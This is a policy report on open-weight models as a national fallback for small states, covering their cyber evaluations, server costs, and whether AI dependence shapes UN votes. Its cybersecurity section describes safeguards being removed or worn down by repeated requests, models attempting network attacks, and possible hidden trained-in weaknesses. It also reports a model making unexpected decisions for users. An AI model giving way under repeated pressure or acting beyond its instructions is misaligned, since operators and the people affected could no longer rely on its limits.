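The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind when it came out on 1 December. It matches the score that Claude Fable 5 reached around 9 June, three days before Washington's order led Anthropic to withdraw that model. A government can now keep Ergo on its own machines, which makes it a much better fallback than any government had in June, although equal scores on an index do not guarantee equal results on a particular job.

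Other measures put Kimi K3.1 Pro even closer to the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on a related index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of realistic programming tasks, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a more capable model, Fable 5.2.

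For most public work, a three-month lag behind closed models makes little difference. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time a skilled person would need. It finds that open and closed models can both do tasks of less than eight hours, but closed models reach tasks of eight to 12 hours about four months earlier. Translating a letter, summarising a case file or answering a question about a permit takes an official minutes or perhaps an hour. Mozilla counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is not good enough for a tax assessment. This applies to closed models too, so an official needs to check the work of either kind.

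The gap matters more when a government wants a model to work alone for days, such as when rewriting an old pension system's software. Open models are now useful even for this kind of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

### Kimi K3 and cybersecurity

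Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, where a small state may most need a strong one. The most detailed evidence is on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and later trained further to make K3.1 Pro. A week after the release, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

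In one of their tests, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to try to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the previous best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

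The other test is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 |

UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. With safeguards on, those models would refuse some security work for ordinary customers, so the practical gap for a small state's security team may be narrower than the scores suggest, unless the team has special access to a closed model.

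In its separate July study, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short security tasks and almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI cautions that the comparison does not show whether open models will match the big jump that closed models made in April 2026. A later Epoch AI note by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, suggests that they have not closed the gap. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model in this field and puts it six to seven months behind closed models.

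Lower prices partly make up for this. One long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost $1.19 but got less far. A government with little money could test many more of its own systems with the cheaper models.

The newest open model may not be the best one for security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. This makes the model less useful to criminals, but also to defenders, who look for the same flaws. A state that wanted a fallback for both office work and network defence would probably need two models.

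### What it takes to hold the model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To run it, an operator has to load all of them into the memory of linked chips. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The table uses Nvidia's B300 chip, which has 288 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia sells it in eight-chip servers with 2.3 terabytes in total.

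| How the parameters are stored | Memory needed | B300 chips to hold it | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte each | 2.8 terabytes | 10 | 2 |
| Half a byte each | 1.4 terabytes | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 terabytes | 6 | 1 |

Moonshot stores most parameters in half a byte and some at higher precision, so the file is slightly larger than the simple calculation gives. The chips also need memory for the text of every conversation in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives one eight-chip B300 server as the minimum and says that most production systems use several. With the previous chip, the B200, the minimum is 16. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to run the model efficiently.

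Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so a server needs a great deal of memory to hold all the parameters but can still answer at a reasonable speed. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia equipment, tested the model on one B300 server, which produced 1,126 tokens per second, or about 35 per user, with 32 requests running at once.

### A small government's bill

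Suppose a small state wants Kimi K3 to serve its whole civil service during a cutoff. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- 20,000 officials each send 20 requests per working day.
- Each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning that the model writes out first.
- A fifth of the day's requests arrive in the busiest hour.
- Each server produces 1,126 tokens per second, as in Openzeka's test.
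- The government keeps one spare server for every ten in use.
- A server costs $550,000, its American list price in April 2026 according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026).
- A server draws 14.5 kilowatts, NVIDIA's figure, and cooling and other losses add half as much again.
- Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the servers last five years.

The officials would use 800 million tokens a day, 160 million of them in the busiest hour. That hour averages about 44,400 tokens per second, which takes 40 servers, or 44 with the spares. The servers would cost about $24 million. They would draw just under one megawatt, about a thousandth of Estonia's average load, and the electricity would cost about $840,000 a year.

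Spread over five years, the hardware and power cost $5.7 million a year, or about $24 a month for each official, which is close to the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription. The building, network and staff cost extra, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the staff alone would cost more than the machines.

Each assumption could be wrong by a large factor. Openzeka used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, and long documents would slow the servers down. But SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip on programming work, more than 40 times Openzeka's rate. The figures are not directly comparable, because SemiAnalysis apparently counts the long inputs as well as the answers. Still, a well-run cluster would probably need far fewer than 40 servers. A government could also use fewer servers by accepting slower service. With 64 requests at once, Openzeka's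 server produced 1,759 tokens per second. At that rate, the same workload would need 26 servers plus spares, and officials would wait about 73 seconds for a full answer instead of 57.

Hardware prices are a harder problem. Fortune (2026) reports that memory shortages will raise the price of Nvidia's AI servers by 15% or more, which would add almost $4 million to the bill. In China, where buyers depend on smuggled machines, the same server costs about $1 million. A state that waited to buy until it had lost legal access to chips might face similar prices, if it could find a seller.

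Renting the same model from Moonshot would be much cheaper. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, this workload would cost about $2.2 million a year, assuming 250 working days and prompts of 1,000 tokens. The government's own servers cost more because it has to buy enough for the busiest hour, and they are mostly idle at night. Using them to translate archives or check software overnight would recover some of the difference. Renting from Moonshot would make the government dependent on a Chinese company instead of an American one.

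Renting the servers instead is a poor bargain at list prices. The hosting company DataPacket rents out its *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* from $40,228 a month, so 14 months' rent would exceed the purchase price.

A government could start with one server and a spare, which would cost about $1.1 million and keep a security team and a few critical offices working.

### Will new open models keep coming?

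Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the open-weight fallback is "at once more capable and more politically exposed than is commonly assumed". The exposure applies to future models, because nobody can recall files that have already been copied. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies now lead, so both the American and Chinese governments could interrupt the supply.

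Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models between July and September 2026 and decided against it. A future ban would apply first to American companies. Hugging Face might have to take down the files, and American clouds might have to stop running the models for customers. Neither step would affect a copy already stored in Tallinn. If Washington also sanctioned a Chinese developer, local firms might refuse to maintain its model for fear of being sanctioned themselves, much as the Dutch provider ProcoliX gave up its work for the International Criminal Court.

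China could limit releases too. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing for the sale of TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to its list of restricted technology exports. It could restrict the weights of a very capable model in the same way. Companies may also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba, whose open Qwen models many governments have adapted, kept the weights of its larger Qwen3-Max private in 2025. Even Moonshot, which announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, took 12 days to publish the weights, and buyers had to rely on its promise until then.

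Chip rules could slow Chinese open-weight releases even without a ban on them. Moonshot attributes the gains in K3.1 Pro to using much more computing power in the last stage of training, and the November 2026 chip rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent that power abroad. K3.1 Pro came out before the rule took effect, so its release is not evidence of whether the rule slows releases.

Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of how far open models would fall behind if releases of better ones were interrupted. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If no better open model appeared for a year, the lag would grow to 16.4 months and the ratio to nearly eight.

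Governments can protect themselves cheaply by adding each strong new model to the reserve that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Kimi K3, for example, fits on an ordinary external drive. Amazon Ergo is an American alternative only about three months behind the leading Chinese model. Switzerland's Apertus comes from neither the United States nor China, but it is much weaker.

### Origin and safeguards

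A Chinese model on a closed government network cannot send data to China, so the greater worry is how it behaves. A buyer cannot check what the model was trained on, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla reviewed came with the full recipe for its training data. Someone could have trained a hidden weakness into the model, and a small testing team might not find it.

Political slant is easier to detect. Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect official positions, and a model trained under them may describe Taiwan as Beijing does. This would embarrass Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan, more than most countries. A government can test for such answers and train some of them away, but only on subjects that its staff think to check.

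Kimi K3 also has ordinary faults. Moonshot warns that it may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The vLLM team found that the model sometimes writes commands to other software in a form that its own tools can't read. An official who asks for a summary would never notice this, but an automated system that pays benefits would need checks and a way to retry failed commands.

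A government that runs an open model takes over work that a closed provider normally does. Anthropic or OpenAI can watch for misuse, block accounts and repair a safeguard when somebody gets round it. With open weights, anyone can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. UK AISI found these refusals weak even before anyone removes them, as DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a security task but did it after a few repeated requests. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation.

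Attackers can download open-weight models too. UK AISI treats the lag of open models as the time defenders have to prepare before others can get today's best hacking abilities without safeguards. A shorter lag therefore gives a small state a better fallback but also less time to repair its systems.

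## Does dependence change how small states vote?

If the United States cut off access to its AI, a government with a good open-weight model on its own servers would lose less than one that rents its models and servers. It might therefore feel freer to vote against the United States on AI. Researchers who study influence at the United Nations disagree about whether states avoid voting against those they depend on.

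One side thinks that a state with a single foreign supplier will tend to vote as the supplier state wishes, usually without being asked. Its officials know they depend on that supplier for chips and models, and they lose little by conceding a vote on a non-binding UN text. The other side thinks that pressure over votes is rare and often fails. Supplier states seldom use their leverage to win one small country's vote, a cutoff would lose their own companies customers, and a government that gives in to an open threat looks weak at home.

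### Threat, reward and silence

Yemen is the usual example of a government punished for its vote. In November 1990 it voted in the Security Council against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive no vote he ever cast, and Washington cut off about $70 million in aid.

Threats have had mixed results since then. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to stop aid to countries that backed a General Assembly resolution against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed 128 to 9. Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, which all received a great deal of American money, voted for it. Four of the nine opponents were tiny Pacific island states.

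Threats seem to have worked better in October 2025 at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The United States threatened governments that supported a carbon charge on shipping with visa restrictions, port fees and tariffs. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Some of the 57 were oil exporters that opposed the charge anyway, so the threats don't fully explain the result. But the vote was close enough that a few frightened governments could have decided it, unlike the vote on Jerusalem.

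A supplier state can also offer a reward. Before the Assembly voted on the members of an AI scientific panel in February 2026, the American representative described a government-wide effort to bring American AI to the world, with development finance and help for "priority markets". She promised exports to "countries that share our commitment to freedom and innovation" and urged other delegations to vote no, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). She did not say that countries would get data centres in return for voting no, but she made the offer and the request in the same short speech.

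Influence is hardest to detect when the supplier sends no message. A government that expects trouble from its supplier may soften its statement, abstain, or have its diplomat miss the vote, since an absence gives the supplier little to complain about.

### When giving way is the cheaper choice

A simple rule describes the decision. A government defers when

p × L > V

Here p is the chance that voting against the supplier causes retaliation, L is the loss from that retaliation, and V is the value the government places on its own position.

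Suppose a country has an annual output of $40 billion, roughly the size of Estonia's economy. Rented foreign models add 0.5% to its output, or $200 million a year, and retaliation would remove them for six months, so L is $100 million. If the government has a tested open-weight fallback that does four-fifths of the work, L falls to $20 million. Deferring becomes the cheaper choice when the probability of retaliation exceeds V divided by L, which the table shows.

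| What the government's position is worth | No fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (a symbolic vote) | 2% | 10% |
| $10 million (a rule with some practical effect) | 10% | 50% |
| $50 million (a rule the country badly wants) | 50% | Never |

All these numbers are illustrative, and no government could measure its own p. The rule is still useful for what it predicts.

States should defer most often on questions that matter little to them. Many deferential votes on symbolic texts would therefore be weak evidence that the same government would defer on a treaty it cared about. But the supplier also cares less about symbolic texts, which lowers p, and the rule does not determine which effect is stronger.

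A small state should be harder to pressure when it votes with many others. A supplier can punish one government for voting against it, but punishing a hundred would badly damage its own export business. This helps explain why small states like to speak through blocs.

Only retaliation that depends on the vote counts towards p, so the American order of June 2026 barely raises it. The order followed a warning from Amazon about Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Users in Paraguay lost access to the model along with everyone else, four months after their government had voted with Washington on AI. The order was a good reason to keep a fallback, but not to vote with the United States, since doing so protected nobody.

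A government may also defer to gain a reward. If a friendly vote raises the chance of a benefit worth R by q, the government defers when p × L + q × R > V. For Paraguay, R could be large, since the Kuntur data centre is meant to bring its state electricity company about $10 million a month. If a friendly vote made the project one percentage point more likely to go ahead, the expected gain would be $1.2 million a year. Voting yes on a panel that was certain to be approved may well have been worth less than that to Paraguay's government.

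The rule assumes that a government decides as a single body and carefully weighs gains and losses, but a foreign minister may want a visit to Washington, and a junior diplomat may vote without instructions. The rule also doesn't cover a government that agrees with its supplier, in which case V is negative and no pressure is necessary.

### What aid and trade did to votes

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner when it could stop the trade with little harm to itself but the partner would struggle to replace it. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for under 2% of Germany's trade. Hirschman also calculated how concentrated each country's trade was and found that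 small countries tended to rely on fewer partners.

Hirschman measured exposure but never tested whether exposed countries changed their policies. In *Beyond Asymmetry* (1978) he criticised his younger self for stopping there. He argued that a dependent state thinks hard about how to escape while a large state has many other concerns, and that this difference in attention can partly offset the difference in power. Estonia and Singapore fit this later argument fairly well, since they have thought about AI supply far more than most of their suppliers have thought about them.

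*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) studies influence more cleanly by comparing each country's aid before, during and after its term on the Council. Ten of the fifteen seats rotate among UN members for two-year terms, so the same country has a valuable vote in some years and none in others. American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% while a country was on the Council. The increase was larger in years when the Council handled important business, and it disappeared soon after the term ended. For a typical developing country, American aid increased by about $16 million a year, or $45 million in an important year.

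That timing is hard to explain except as payment for influence. But Kuziemko and Werker measured only the money, so some of it may not have changed any votes.

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) compared the votes of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 with the types of aid they received. Countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often, and the link was strongest for grants and general budget support, which governments can spend fairly freely. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. Because the United States may give more aid to countries that already vote with it, the study used statistical methods meant to isolate the part of aid that does not depend on past votes. The results therefore depend on the assumptions behind those methods.

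The best-known result on trade comes from *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2013), which studied how African and Latin American countries voted in the UN General Assembly from 1992 to 2006 on human rights in particular countries. The more a country traded with China, the closer its votes were to China's. The study also tried to account for the possibility that friendly votes led to more trade.

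Other researchers have found weaker effects or better explanations. Kegley and Hook (1991) examined the Reagan administration's open policy of tying aid to UN votes and found no sign that it made recipients more likely to vote with the United States. Strüver (2016) traced much of other countries' agreement with China to similar domestic politics and levels of development, which leaves less for trade to explain. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) pointed out that the usual measure, the share of votes on which two countries agree, can change because the Assembly voted on different subjects that year, even if neither government changed its position. They estimated each government's position from resolutions that recur from year to year, which gives a steadier measure.

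This research makes it plausible that dependence has modest effects on minor votes, and money the donor controls seems to produce them more reliably than trade. Rented AI looks more like trade, because companies sell it to almost anyone and Washington cannot give a friendly country extra access to a model already on general sale. Chip licences and development finance are much more like aid, because officials decide on them country by country. If AI dependence changes votes, the effect should therefore appear first in states waiting for a licence or a loan, such as would-be hosts of data centres.

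### The vote of 12 February 2026

In August 2025 the Assembly had agreed without a vote to set up the panel. Its 40 experts will write a yearly assessment of AI's risks and opportunities but cannot bind any government. The Assembly would normally have approved the list of experts by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

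The General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 members had no recorded vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

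Many small states openly opposed Washington. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU's members and fifteen other countries, and 25 of the states it spoke for are small by the ten-million limit. They included Armenia, although few governments have more at stake in an American licence than Armenia, which hosts Firebird's data centre. Switzerland and Norway also joined the statement, as did Israel, which has about ten million people and usually votes with the United States. El Salvador and Estonia, co-chairs of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, praised the appointments too, although El Salvador's president gets on well with Trump.

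States can disagree comfortably in a joint statement because no single member stands out. This fits the prediction about crowds, but it fits the sceptics' view equally well. When the biggest supplier of AI asked the whole Assembly for its vote, only one country voted as asked.

It is unclear whether dependence explains Ukraine's abstention. Its delegate supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, he said, had links to a large state-owned bank. That reason is believable, and Ukraine also joined the Cypriot statement. But abstaining also avoided irritating Washington, on which Ukraine depends for much more than software. Tunisia gave no reason in the debate.

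### Why Paraguay voted no

Paraguay did not speak either, so its motives can only be inferred. It belongs to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, and its neighbour Uruguay had just spoken for the group, supporting the panel and regretting that anyone had called a vote.

The AI-dependence explanation rests on what Paraguay hoped to get. It has spare hydropower to sell and was courting American data-centre developers. In 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators that somebody smart would "go down to Paraguay and open up an AI facility" (The Brazilian Report's *Dam Yankees*). Two months before the vote, the senior American diplomat in Asunción called the potential for economic and technological partnership "nearly limitless" (MercoPress' *Paraguay among key US allies, says Charge d'Affaires*, 2025).

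Trade between Paraguay and the United States is also lopsided in Hirschman's sense. *Paraguay*, a page from the US trade representative's office, puts it at $5.7 billion in 2025, up 35.5% from the year before. That is more than a tenth of Paraguay's annual output but less than 0.1% of American trade.

But Paraguay sides with the United States on subjects unrelated to AI. CiberCuba's *Which Latin American countries abstained or voted against Cuba at the UN?* reports that in October 2025 Paraguay was one of seven countries that voted against condemning the American embargo on Cuba. It had done the same in 1993, long before AI data centres were an issue. It voted against a resolution on Palestinian self-determination in December 2025, and against another on a peaceful settlement on 1 December 2026, according to Última Hora's *Paraguay y Argentina votan ante la ONU en contra de "solución pacífica"*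 (2026). Latin America Reports' *Paraguay's Cold War diplomacy* (2025), an opinion piece, describes its support for Israel and Taiwan as long-standing. Under Presidents Peña and Trump, the two governments have also signed a security pact and a civil nuclear agreement, which LatinNews' *Paraguay* (2026) connects to a wider alignment between Washington and right-leaning governments in the region.

A general friendship of this kind explains Paraguay's vote better than AI does, but not fully. Argentina has a similar government and told a UN committee that the organisation's central mission is peace and security and everything else is secondary (United Nations). This is very close to the American argument against the panel, yet Argentina neither opposed the panel nor abstained. Micronesia, Nauru and Palau voted with the United States on Palestinian self-determination (United Nations). Micronesia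 and Palau rely on American money and defence far more than Paraguay does, but they did not vote against the panel either.

Paraguay sometimes votes differently from the United States. In November 2025 it voted for a text on preventing an arms race in outer space that only the United States and Israel opposed (United Nations, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee*, 2025). It also did not join Argentina, Israel and the United States, the only countries to oppose a counter-terrorism resolution in mid-2026 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*). This suggests that something about the panel mattered to Paraguay, or to whoever instructed its delegate.

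Paraguay's ties to Taiwan may also explain its no vote. China strongly supports a central UN role in AI, and Paraguay is one of twelve countries that recognise Taipei instead of Beijing, according to the Rio Times. All but the Holy See are UN members, but Paraguay was the only one of them to vote no. Taiwan also shared Paraguay's hopes for AI, and the two announced their joint computing centre three months after the vote, so this explanation partly overlaps with the data-centre one.

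Most likely, a friendly government granted an open request at no loss to itself, perhaps with investment in mind. If AI dependence had a larger effect, there would probably have been more than one such vote, because the other states with American licences and data centres had at least as much to lose.

### The members who did not vote

The 72 missing votes look more suspicious, since a state afraid to take a position would most naturally be absent. A fair test compares them with ordinary absences. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026) lists the tallies of the Assembly's recorded resolutions, and subtracting each total from 193 gives the number of members that took no part.

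| Recorded vote | Date | Members not voting |
|---|---|---|
| International day for Indigenous women and girls | 26 November 2025 | 65 |
| Revised budget estimates | 15 April 2026 | 64 |
| International Criminal Court's report | 11 November 2025 | 55 |
| International Wellness Day | 10 March 2026 | 49 |
| High-level meeting on HIV | 24 April 2026 | 43 |
| Climate opinion of the World Court | 20 May 2026 | 16 |
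| Embargo on Cuba | October 2025 | 9 |

None of the resolutions listed up to early June had as many absences as the panel vote on 12 February, but two came close. The ten recorded resolutions from March to May 2026 had between 8 and 64 absences, with a median of about 31. About 41 of the absences on 12 February need a special explanation if the median counts as normal, and about eight if the highest figure does.

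Some states may have missed the vote for ordinary reasons. The Assembly voted in a meeting of about 40 minutes on a Thursday afternoon. Most delegations had probably expected the list of names before them to pass without a vote. Members that owe two full years of contributions lose their vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter, and Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to recover theirs just before the meeting. This rule usually affects only a handful of members at a time, so it can't explain many of the absences. Small missions with three or four diplomats also miss a lot of meetings, so a simple comparison would find small states among the absentees even if nobody had pressured them.

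A government might also have stayed away for the opposite reason, because it disliked the panel but wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Group of 77 or China. Official voting records name the members that did not vote but don't include their reasons. The record for the climate opinion, for example, only counts them (United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026)). A better test would compare each state's absence with its usual attendance, then check whether the unusual absentees were the ones waiting for American chips or finance. Even a clear pattern would not mean that the absences changed the result, because the count would still have been 117 to 74 if all 72 absentees had voted with the United States.

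### Two earlier votes on AI

The Assembly had already voted on AI ten weeks earlier, on 1 December 2025, and the United States lost both times.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 | 22 |
| Members of the scientific panel (February 2026) | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |

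The military resolution arranged informal talks among states in Geneva. Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Argentina was among the five that abstained (United Nations). No state clearly under ten million people voted with the United States. Paraguay neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it probably voted in favour. Its AI ambitions did not lead it to follow Washington on AI in general.

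Attendance was much higher in December because the Assembly held dozens of disarmament votes in one sitting, and delegations that came for one stayed for the rest. This also supports the more mundane explanations for the absences in February.

The nuclear resolution asks for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, interprets the vote as a split between nuclear-armed states and the others. That fits the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no and have no nuclear weapons. The Central African Republic, a small state, relies on Russian forces for its security, so if dependence affected its vote, it was military dependence on Russia.

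The 44 abstentions are also informative, because governments usually abstain when their own position conflicts with that of a state that protects them. Only two members abstained in the February vote on the panel, so most of those present seem not to have felt that conflict.

### What a roll call leaves out

Voting records don't show whether a state voted to please another state or out of conviction. Paraguay's no vote would look the same whether its government feared Washington, hoped for investment or thought the panel was a waste of money. A single vote by one country is also far too little data for the methods that Dreher and colleagues applied to three decades of votes.

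Pressure may have most of its effect before anyone votes. When a supplier objects to a paragraph during drafting, other governments can remove it, and the weaker text then passes by consensus. The Assembly adopted by consensus the resolution that created the panel, so there are no recorded votes that could show deference. Studies of votes also miss agreements made outside the UN, which a state may never be invited to join or may quietly decide not to sign.

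The American chip rule of November 2026 offers a rare chance for a better test because it singled out Singapore and four larger countries at the same time, for reasons unrelated to their UN votes. Researchers could compare changes in how these five vote and speak on AI after the rule with changes in similar countries. With so few countries, they would detect only a large change, and they would still need to interview diplomats to learn why it happened.

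## Where small states have shaped AI safety rules, and what leverage they have

A free vote helps a government only in forums that admit it, and governments have written much of their AI policy in smaller groups. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none.

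The sample included a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could have belonged to all seven initiatives. The number of countries that belonged to none, 118, is more informative because it is about three-fifths of the UN's membership. The count leaves out a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which every member could take part. Most small states therefore had a seat only in forums open to every country, and not in those where the states with large AI companies meet. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, only three of the 28 countries were clearly small: Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland.

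### Open and closed forums

The table compares six forums that discussed AI in 2026.

| Forum | Who could take part | Small states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July | All 193 UN members | El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired | A summary that binds nobody |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Any government that wished to sign | 10 of the first 20 countries | A request for mandatory testing |
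| Paris Call, November | Any government, company or group that wished to sign | 4 of 9 governments | Voluntary commitments |
| G7 summit at Évian, June | The G7 and its guests | None among the members or partner countries | Nine declarations |
| White House accord, September | AI companies and the US administration | None | Voluntary commitments with deadlines |
| US–China talks, November | The two governments | None | Separate accounts from each side |

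*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to Évian as partner countries, along with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. None of the partner countries was a small state, but Mistral, a French start-up, had a place at a leaders' lunch.

The White House accord may do more to protect people in small states than anything the UN has agreed. Reuters reports that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the administration they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A Singaporean or Estonian who uses their models would benefit from a good audit, but neither country's government helped decide what the auditors will look for.

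Chatham House explains why the two largest AI powers avoid enforceable agreements. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, so it gains little from an international limit. China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the American side announced an understanding on human control of military decisions. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America, so other governments have no text to which they can hold either side.

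### From the Finnish and Norwegian call to the Paris Call

Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre tried to get round this deadlock by writing their own text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They published it on 21 September with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. Ten of the 20 countries were small. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, a borderline small state, signed even though they rely heavily on American chips and the United States had not signed.

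Britain, France and Japan were also missing (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Seven weeks later all three signed the Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November. An early list from Canada had only six governments (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and does not include Singapore.

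| Subject | Call of September 2026 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Compliance with national standards; developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Timely sharing, and a common way to classify them |
| New institution | Explore one that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when models cross agreed thresholds | None; signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |
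| Countries without testers | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Non-sensitive results in a standard format and a public repository |
| Companies | None signed | Nine on the Dutch list, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |

The Paris signatories named the September call among the work their own text built on, so Finland and Norway helped shape the agenda. Their effect on the result is less certain. France had hosted an AI summit in 2025 and would probably have produced a declaration anyway, and the Paris text weakened or dropped the strongest requests from September. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak.

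In exchange for the softer wording, the governments got commitments from companies that build frontier models. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training or internal use. The September signatories included no developer, so they could only request such commitments.

### Costa Rica and the resolution of 2025

Costa Rica, with about five million people, worked through the UN, where it and Spain co-facilitated the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI governance. Co-facilitators collect other governments' objections and circulate new drafts until nobody is willing to block the text. Costa Rica and Spain had reached a fourth revision by 17 July 2025, and the Assembly adopted the final version by consensus on 26 August.

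The table compares the second revision, from June (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, 2025), with the final text (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025).

| Subject | June draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Encourages disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Experts from one country | No limit | At most two of the 40 |
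| Capacity | Only the words "capacity gaps" | Help for developing countries with high-performance computing and skills |
| Open models | Not a topic | A topic for the Dialogue |
| Next step | A chapter on AI in a later UN review | Talks among governments to agree on priorities, led by the 2027 co-chairs |
| Military AI | Outside the UN compact behind the resolution | Expressly outside the work of the panel and the Dialogue |

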